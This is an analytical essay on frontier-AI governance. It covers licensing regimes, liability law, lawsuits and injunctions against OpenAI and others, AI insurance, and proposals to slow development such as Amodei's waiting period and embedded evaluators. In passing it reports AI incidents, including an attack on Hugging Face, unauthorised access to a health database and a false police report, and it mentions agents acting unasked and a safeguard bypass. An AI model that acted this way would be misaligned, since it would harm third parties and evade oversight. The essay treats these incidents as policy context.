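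China has also proposed rules for research itself. In August 2025, ministries published draft measures that would require a second ethics review, by experts, for work such as merging humans with machines or building highly autonomous decision systems, according to Mondaq. This review would happen before there was a service to register, though the draft lists types of research rather than levels of danger.

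The registration system still shows that a government can require more than a thousand services to get permission without stopping the industry. According to ABC Color, generative AI had over 700 million Chinese users in June 2026. But this may be possible because the examination is light and does not cover training. A system that tested seriously for catastrophic abilities would need to examine far fewer models at much greater length.

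### Western laws without a licence

The European Union and two American states identify the most capable models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Their laws allow developers to release a model without prior approval.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
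| Main duties | Test the model, reduce severe risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Applies from | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

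Of these three, only the European law gives a regulator clear power over the model itself. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The FDA has similar power over drugs already on sale, but drugs also need its approval before they are sold, and the European law requires no such approval for models. Because the Commission has to show that a model poses a serious risk, the model stays on the market when the evidence is weak in both directions, whereas a licensing system would keep it off.

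The American laws mostly require developers to disclose information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024. The state's SB 53 is less strict and closer to the "trust but verify" principle that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, so developers are not the only judges of their own compliance.

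A developer with a lax safety plan can easily pass an audit that checks whether it has followed its own plan. California's fine of one million dollars is only 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the state's full duties, so the law depends much more on publicity than on the penalty. New York cannot fine anyone until 2027, and the Commission gained its power to fine only in August 2026.

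Outside these duties, governments still need a developer's consent to test its models. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British government's AI Security Institute in 2026. If Britain had required a licence that depended on this testing, Anthropic could not have sold the model there without submitting it.

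### From licensing models to licensing auditors

Most American proposals for a real licence date from 2023. In May of that year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that an agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues proposed building up safety standards and reporting duties first, then adding licences only for the highest-risk activities if weaker measures seemed inadequate. They thought a licence for release might not be enough, because thieves could steal a model, or staff could use it, before release. They therefore considered a second licence for development, which they compared to the American rules for experimental aircraft and dangerous germs.

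They did not think the models of 2023 justified this, and they warned that acting before evaluators had good tests could lock in bad rules. Their first condition was evidence of possible large-scale harm. OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, which comes close to meeting that condition. It is less clear whether the tests are good enough, since evaluators still disagree about how serious a bypass like the one in Fable 5 is.

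Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system in September 2023. An independent body would have licensed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, as well as models for sensitive uses such as facial recognition. Applicants would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. Models for sensitive uses are much more numerous and less relevant to catastrophes, and licensing them would have covered many firms far from the frontier of AI development.

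Two years later, the same senators introduced the weaker *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as testing before a model reaches the market. But the bill does not require the model to pass, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if it did terribly.

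The tests would still inform later regulation, because the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows how to measure the danger, since officials would learn by testing real models before they had to refuse any. But a department that held the weights of every leading American model would be an attractive target for thieves. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. A wider bill from Senator Blackburn's office includes a programme with the same name.

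The *FRONTIER Act* would require companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to be assessed by independent organizations licensed by the Department of Commerce. These organizations would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, as well as whether it follows its own plan. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That comparison is difficult even for a drug with one purpose, and it is close to guesswork for a model that hundreds of millions of people use for many purposes.

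An organization could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. This gives it a good reason to search carefully for problems, and perhaps also to recommend more repairs than necessary.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would allow release without prior approval but let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill followed the attack on Hugging Face but might not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies only to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests.

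### Capture

If officials can refuse a product worth billions, its maker has a strong reason to influence them, and can do so without bribery. Frontier developers know more about their models than the regulator does and can offer far higher salaries, so an official may come to rely on the companies' judgement or hope to work for them. Drug companies' fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on new drugs, and the arrangement that introduced those fees also set deadlines for the agency's reviews.

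*Certified Safe* presents the Federal Aviation Administration as a model regulator, citing a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But the agency had also delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane abroad in 2018 and 2019. Delegation had seemed sensible because the employees understood the plane best. An AI regulator without enough experts would be tempted to delegate to developers for the same reason.

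Anderljung and colleagues suggest involving many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating officials and making officials wait before joining a company they regulated. These precautions are reasonable, but some of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which critics could take as evidence that the industry was already helping to write its own licensing rules.

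Companies can also shape a law before there is a regulator to capture. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the tech trade group CCIA wants one national standard in place of state laws and estimates, using its own assumptions, that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act* would have blocked states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A revision announced in November would let stricter state laws stand.

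A government may also use licensing for its own ends. Chinese registration requires loyalty to "core socialist values". An American administration could delay the licence of a company it disliked and cite caution as the reason. The export order against Fable 5 shows how little explanation a company might receive. A law can limit such misuse with deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal, but these safeguards would not fully solve the problem because courts tend to defer to officials on technical and security questions.

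### Small firms and open models

A $10 million test would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it could double the costs of a start-up that spends $10 million. In the drug industry, many small companies make discoveries and then sell them to large ones that can afford Phase 3 trials. Licensing could have the same effect on AI and protect the firms that are already ahead. The usual response is to set a high threshold for the rules to apply. The *FRONTIER Act* exempts small firms from its main duties, and Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for newcomers. A high threshold protects start-ups while they stay small, but they still face the barrier just as they become large enough to challenge the leaders.

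A high threshold also misses dangerous models that need less computing. Developers learn to get the same abilities from fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time. However, the *FRONTIER Act* would only let officials raise it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a way to replace the measure altogether if it stops working.

Open-weight models would have the most trouble getting a licence. The senators' 2025 bill counts publishing the weights as release. Under a full licence, the developer would have to show that its model was safe even after users had removed the safeguards. That could amount to a ban on open release for the most capable models, though developers could still release less capable ones openly, as before.

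An American licence would not stop anyone from downloading a Chinese model, but China may be creating its own check on models released abroad. In October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax registered open releases and overseas licensing with the authorities, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The government said that most AI technology could still leave the country and that it would simplify the procedure for open-source technology. The controls are meant to protect national security rather than foreign users, but the government could one day use the same procedure to hold back a dangerous model.

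### Where a licence stops

Of the instruments discussed so far, licensing gives developers the strongest financial incentive to be careful, provided that the tests can distinguish a careful developer from a fast one. It also binds every firm that wants to sell in the country, including foreign firms such as Apple in China. The regulator of a large market has influence well beyond its borders, because few developers would willingly give up American or European customers.

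But a licence for release, like the limited release in the economic model, does not cover training or accidents inside the company. A licence for training, as in *Certified Safe*, could impose security conditions on training, but only for developers the regulator has authority over. White reports that China's foreign ministry has said the country has no plans to slow its AI development.

Drug approval has lasted since 1938, and Congress strengthened it after a second disaster. Licensing for frontier AI does not yet have comparable political support. In February 2026, the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill, which contained no licensing requirement, died in the state senate. Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*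 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes their plans for AI as still unclear. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

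## Liability: California's SB 1047, the lawsuits and insurance

No American law requires a licence for a frontier model, but people harmed by a model can sue its developer under rules much older than AI. By November 2026, nine states, four nonprofits and dozens of private plaintiffs had sued one or more frontier developers. Most want compensation for past harm, and some also want judges to stop the companies from building new models.

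### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed judging reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2,000 of harm, the expected harm is $20. A developer that omits a filter that would remove the danger is negligent if the filter costs $12 but not if it costs $30, in which case the victims receive no compensation.

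Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. The developer makes the same decision about the filter as it would under negligence. It buys a filter that costs 12 to avoid an expected 20 in damages, but not one that costs 30. The two rules differ when no affordable filter exists. A strictly liable developer will not release a model that earns only 15, because it expects to pay 20 in damages. Under negligence, it releases the model and keeps the 15. Nobody yet knows how to make a frontier model reliably safe, so much of its danger may be the kind that no affordable filter removes.

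Under product liability law, a manufacturer is strictly liable when a unit leaves the factory with a fault, meaning it is liable however careful it was. But complaints about AI mostly concern the design or a missing warning. In those cases, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the harm, a test close to negligence. They must also decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

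### Shavell's four conditions

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four conditions for choosing between lawsuits and rules set in advance:

1. Knowledge. If firms understand the danger better than officials do, liability lets them choose the precautions.
2. Ability to pay. If the harm could exceed what a firm owns, liability deters too little.
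3. The chance of a lawsuit. If victims cannot tell who harmed them, or the harm appears years later, the firm may never face a claim.
4. Running costs. Courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise everyone all the time.

The first and last conditions usually favour liability, and the other two can favour regulation. Liability works fairly well when a chatbot gives one user dangerous medical advice, because the company can pay and the conversation is on record. It works much less well when criminals use a model to attack a hospital, since the hospital may never learn which model they used.

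Liability also works poorly for catastrophes because a developer could not pay for all the harm. Developers' better knowledge of the risks favors liability, but less so when an optimistic developer underestimates the damages it will owe. There are so few frontier developers that supervising them all would cost little compared with the possible harm. Shavell concluded that society should generally combine liability with regulation, since neither handles every danger well alone.

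### When the harm is larger than the firm

A developer that owns only 500 cannot pay for harm of 2,000, so it is judgment-proof for the other 1,500. With a 1 percent chance of the accident, it expects to pay 5 instead of 20, so it will not buy the filter for 12. Raising the damages to 20,000 would not help, because the developer could still lose only 500. For the same reason, it gains nothing by making a possible disaster smaller unless the damage falls below 500.

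Frontier developers are very rich, but a catastrophe could cost far more than they have. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's registration to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand. A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss costs society $10 million in expectation. If Anthropic could pay out only the $131 billion, its expected payment would be $131,000.

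A company has assets besides cash. Investors expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, and its owners would lose that value too. But the shares would probably be worth little after such an accident, and victims would have to compete for payment with suppliers, to whom the company has promised roughly $800 billion for computing.

### Weil's damages for warning accidents

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's loss, when an accident showed that the developer had risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happened, while it could still afford to.

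Suppose the developer with the one-in-a-million risk also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a warning accident. Extra damages of $10 billion after that accident would cost it an expected $10 million, which restores the missing incentive. In general, the extra damages must equal *pL*/*q*, where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* the loss and *q* the chance of the warning accident.

Under the same formula, the remedy fails when the catastrophe is too likely. If the chance were one in 10,000, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. The remedy therefore works best for remote catastrophes that usually give a warning first. It can do little about risks as large as some developers themselves describe, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly.

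A developer might also prevent the warning accident without reducing the larger danger, for example by blocking only the kind of mistake that led to an award. Weil would direct the largest awards to cases where preventing the accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. But a jury would then have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe that has never happened and judge how the accident relates to it.

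Existing law is another obstacle. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the warning accident caused $100 million in damage, extra damages of $10 billion would be 100 times the compensation.

### How SB 1047 joined safety duties to liability

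In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that combined liability with duties that applied before any harm occurred. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, along with some models built from them. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

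SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to test the model for dangerous abilities and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

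"Reasonable care" is a negligence standard, and the bill listed what courts were to consider in applying it: how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other developers of similar models. A developer whose precautions were worse than its rivals' would have been easier to sue. This would have given firms a legal reason to match one another's safety practices, but the comparison would also have protected them if they had all taken weak precautions.

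Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sought damages, plus a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the first penalty would have been at most $10 million, so the damages mattered more. Amendments made that August removed fines for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous practice before it caused harm.

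OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Critics feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be held liable for what others did with them. Bengio and Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic judged that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Smaller models could be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He was partly right about small models, since cheaper ones have caught up with the most advanced models within months. But a rule based on the setting would miss a terrorist consulting a general-purpose model at home, which is much closer to the kind of case the bill was meant to address. California's later law,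 SB 53, does not include the bill's duty of care.

### Europe's withdrawn directive and SB 813

In February 2025, the European Commission also announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. In some cases, judges would have presumed that a developer's fault had led to the harmful output unless the developer showed otherwise. Both measures would have helped victims who could not examine the system that had harmed them.

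The EU still has a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence, but it compensates only individuals, not organizations. A patient injured because a hospital's software failed might have a claim under it, but the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses.

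In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A specialist certifier may well judge a model better than a jury, but a developer gains less from further precautions once it is certified, and a certifier that pays no damages has less to lose from a mistake than the victims do.

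### Lawsuits over self-harm and violence

Most existing cases concern harm to individual users. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* describes seven suits filed in California in November 2025, which accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product after ChatGPT conversations about suicide or delusions. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by October 2026, some over alleged help with planning mass shootings.

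Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. The ten counts include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole public shares, such as health or safety. OpenAI has called the shooting a tragedy but denies that ChatGPT was responsible. It moved the case to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

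Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say the company misled users about safety and that ChatGPT encouraged young people to harm themselves. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and was improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* adds that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

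None of these states has proved its allegations in court yet. The closest comparable result is from New Mexico's social media case against Meta, in which a jury found 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $375 million. The court then ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair a public nuisance. Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per wilful violation, twice New Mexico's limit, so 75,000 wilful violations there could bring penalties of $750 million.

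Sums like these give a company good reason to change how its chatbot responds to teenagers, but much less reason to slow the training of its next model, because a faster developer would owe nothing if its chatbot behaved well.

### How a lawsuit becomes a pause

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can issue a temporary one before trial. On 28 September 2026, Florida asked for an injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval. It also asked for five orders about children, advertising and chatbot design. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI, by calling for binding rules, had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

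Florida would turn a consumer protection case into something like a licence for development. The judge would have to decide who counts as an independent tester, what they should test and whether a small update makes a new model. A regulator would work out such questions over years with expert staff.

| Plaintiffs | Defendants | What they want stopped | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Development of any AI model | With independent safeguards and approval |
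| Eight states | OpenAI | Models that can improve themselves | When OpenAI can ensure that they share human values |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | Models more capable than today's best, and AI that directs AI research on its own | When safety measures have caught up |

Nobody can currently ensure that a self-improving model shares human values, so the eight states' condition would work as a ban with no end date.

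Injunctions before trial are hard to get. A federal plaintiff must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favour the order (NBC Bay Area, *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big*). In March 2025, a judge refused to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company because she thought a central legal question was a "toss-up". Florida is also seeking an order before trial, but argues that under state law it need only show that it will probably win (Sutton 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

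Even if Florida wins, the injunction may not apply where OpenAI trains its models. The law Florida relies on makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", and *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* (Tom's Hardware) doubts that an injunction would have force beyond Florida. OpenAI had already paused training when Florida filed its motion, and it restarted three days later. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

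### The suit against five developers

The nonprofits' suit of 12 November is the most far-reaching. Nagle's *Just the Docs* reports that Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want an immediate order against all five companies. They sued in San Francisco, where a California court can control development more easily than a Florida court could.

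The nonprofits' only claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop an unlawful business practice. They allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this law, so the nonprofits have little to gain from a settlement that leaves AI development unchanged.

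The advocacy groups suing AI companies first have to show that the companies cost them money or property. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may be able to meet this requirement.

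It is harder to say whether building a frontier model counts as a nuisance. California courts have used nuisance law to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. And the paint cases concerned a known poison already on people's walls, whereas the nonprofits mainly fear a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

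The opening paragraph of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the Hugging Face attack and four other incidents, including access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face attack, so the parties will dispute its legal meaning rather than whether it occurred. But all five incidents involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so the other defendants can argue that nobody has shown they did anything similar.

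Private plaintiffs might also be unable to afford an injunction before trial. A California judge who grants one must normally require them to guarantee the other side's losses, up to a set amount, in case the order turns out to be wrong. A freeze on five frontier developers could cost the companies billions of dollars, and no nonprofit could afford a guarantee anywhere near that size.

Florida and the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements. Florida quotes OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, and the nonprofits quote a document Anthropic filed two days before they sued. These statements are strong evidence because a company can hardly dismiss its own chief scientist as an alarmist. But using them in court also gives companies a reason to warn the public less. Securities law limits how much a company selling shares can hold back, because investors can sue if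 it hides a serious risk.

### What insurers will cover

Anthropic told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. The warning is on page 53 of the 10 November 2026 amendment to its registration statement, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the same passage and notes that companies routinely disclose a wide range of risks. The warning therefore doesn't prove that insurers have refused Anthropic, though it is consistent with what they are doing elsewhere.

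Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states. This is a count of filings, not of policies or customers. Insurers also sell special AI policies, but some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. Either condition could rule out coverage for the case that worries people most, in which an agent does something nobody asked for.

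The developers' own insurance was small. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money instead. Anthropic was then paying a $1.5 billion settlement, partly from its own resources, so a single case could cost five times what OpenAI's insurance covered. Setting money aside helps pay claims but does not reduce the judgment-proof problem, because the company still cannot lose more than it has.

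### When insurance makes a developer safer

The developer in the earlier example owns 500 and could cause harm of 2,000. If the law required it to insure the full 2,000, a fair premium would be 20 without the filter and nothing with it. The developer would then buy the filter for 12 to save 20, even though its assets have not changed. It would not buy this insurance voluntarily, because going without costs it only 5 in expectation.

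The insurer must also be able to tell whether the filter is in place. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the filter saves the developer nothing. Insurance then makes the developer less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a customer, adjust its premium, refuse to pay if it breaks agreed safety rules, or fund research into safer methods. They have also failed by charging too little to win business or by encouraging customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare disasters that hurt people other than the firm's customers. Unlike customers, who already punish a company whose product hurts them, these people can only go to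 court.

Insurance can also correct for a developer's optimism about the danger, because the developer has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. But if many insurers compete, the developer can buy from the most optimistic of them. Trout recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through one specialized insurer or a mutual owned by its customers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, though other organizations funded the research.

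In a mutual insurer, each developer would help pay for its rivals' accidents and so would want them to be careful. The insurer might also be able to require inspections that no developer would otherwise allow. Premiums would still be hard to set because there is no record of AI catastrophes to base them on, and there may not be enough money to cover one.

The American nuclear industry has used a similar arrangement since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A plant's operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do. Supporters say that nobody would have built plants without the cap and that victims can count on a large fund. Critics see the cap as a subsidy because it legally excuses the industry from paying the full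 damages of the worst accidents.

Removing the cap on liability would not give an operator the money to pay. Japanese law set no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed after the 2011 disaster. Compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, but the company was insured for 120 billion yen and survived only because the government supported it. Both countries also require a plant to have a licence to operate, so neither relies on liability alone to keep reactors safe.

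### Premiums, rivals and court orders

In the two-firm example, compulsory insurance could make firms pay for the risk of an accident before one happens. If a fast firm has a one-in-ten chance of an accident that causes damages of 60, its fair premium would be 6, while a careful firm's would be zero. Since a firm gains only 5 by racing against a careful rival, both would choose to be careful. If an insurer could not tell fast firms from careful ones, it would charge both the same premium, and they would race as before.

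Liability law applies to every company that does business in a state, so it also binds rivals, at least those with something to lose there. A foreign developer that publishes its weights and has no American assets can largely ignore an American judgment. Injunctions are narrower because they bind only the defendants. Florida's injunction would stop OpenAI but leave Google and Anthropic free to overtake it. OpenAI's spokesman made a similar complaint when he asked for policies covering "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit would bind five competitors, but no Chinese developer.

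How long a lawsuit's effect lasts depends on how the case ends. If an appeal court held a developer strictly liable for what its agents do, every later developer in that state would have to plan for that liability. A settlement like Character.AI's creates no such precedent. The injunction Florida wants against OpenAI would end with the case, and OpenAI could then train new models without anyone's approval unless the final judgment required it.

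## Three designs for slowing the frontier: a waiting period, a ban and chips that cannot train

A judge can stop only the companies in the case. In a letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers asked the US government for a way to slow the whole field if necessary. Three designs followed that autumn. Amodei proposed making developers wait before using a new model to build the next one. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses people at most mental work, and halting advanced development until a new federal department could supervise it. The "hardwired pause", a research proposal of October 2026, would replace the chips that can train frontier models with chips that can only run approved ones.

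### Amodei's outline for a law

Amodei's five principles would apply only to frontier companies. Developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they began training a new frontier model, when they began using one internally and when they released it. Government agencies or licensed outside firms would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block training and internal use as well as releases. This would cover accidents that start inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face. But developers could go ahead unless the regulator objected, so the regulator would have to find the danger in time.

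Embedded evaluators are meant to help with that. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says their job is to check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reports that Altman promised to admit them the same day Amodei's September essay appeared. The companies have let evaluators in, thezvi writes, but have not given them employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

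He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to game them. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. The power to block a model would make the reports and tests more effective, provided the law specified which results should lead to a block.

Amodei's fifth principle is supposed to supply that rule. The regulator would block the training or deployment of any model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He does not propose specific thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

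Anthropic has been more specific about which developers regulation should cover. Its June 2026 framework, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarizes, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months.

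In October, the press reported on a draft bill from Anthropic with a threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses almost the same numbers. In SB 53, they describe harm that a model might contribute to, so a developer has to plan for it in advance. It is therefore not a serious fault in the thresholds that the Hugging Face attack killed nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, cost nowhere near $1 billion. The weakness is that the duty depends on a forecast, so a developer can avoid it by judging a disaster too unlikely to count.

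Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed a limit on capability. A fixed limit would be simpler than Amodei's condition because nobody would have to judge whether safety had kept up. It would still require a test to detect when a model has reached the limit, preferably before training goes past it.

The White House accord of 29 September is the nearest thing to an existing agreement. Amodei says it called for industry-wide measures similar to embedded evaluators. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine.

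### How much a wait slows development

Amodei would bar a much more capable model from helping to develop later frontier models for its first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

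Suppose a developer takes 90 days to get from one model to the next. A 60-day waiting period would lengthen that cycle by 67 percent if all work stopped during the wait. But staff could keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, a day's work with the old one achieves two thirds as much, so each day of waiting delays the developer by only a third of a day.

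| Wait | Added if all work stops | Added if work continues with the old model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own rule) | 16% | 5% |
| 60 days | 67% | 22% |
| 90 days | 100% | 33% |

In general, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days, where *s* is how many times faster research goes with the new model. The delay is small when each model is only slightly better at AI research than the last, and it grows as the improvements get larger. This is sensible for a safeguard, since large improvements are the ones that could lead to runaway progress.

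The effect is even greater if development speeds up. If the first cycle takes 90 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into 180 days without a wait. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, however fast development becomes, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

A developer could try to avoid the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, none "much more capable" than the last. The law could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed its wait. Evaluators would then have to check which model was doing which work, a large task at a company like Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code.

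### What Sanders and Casar would ban

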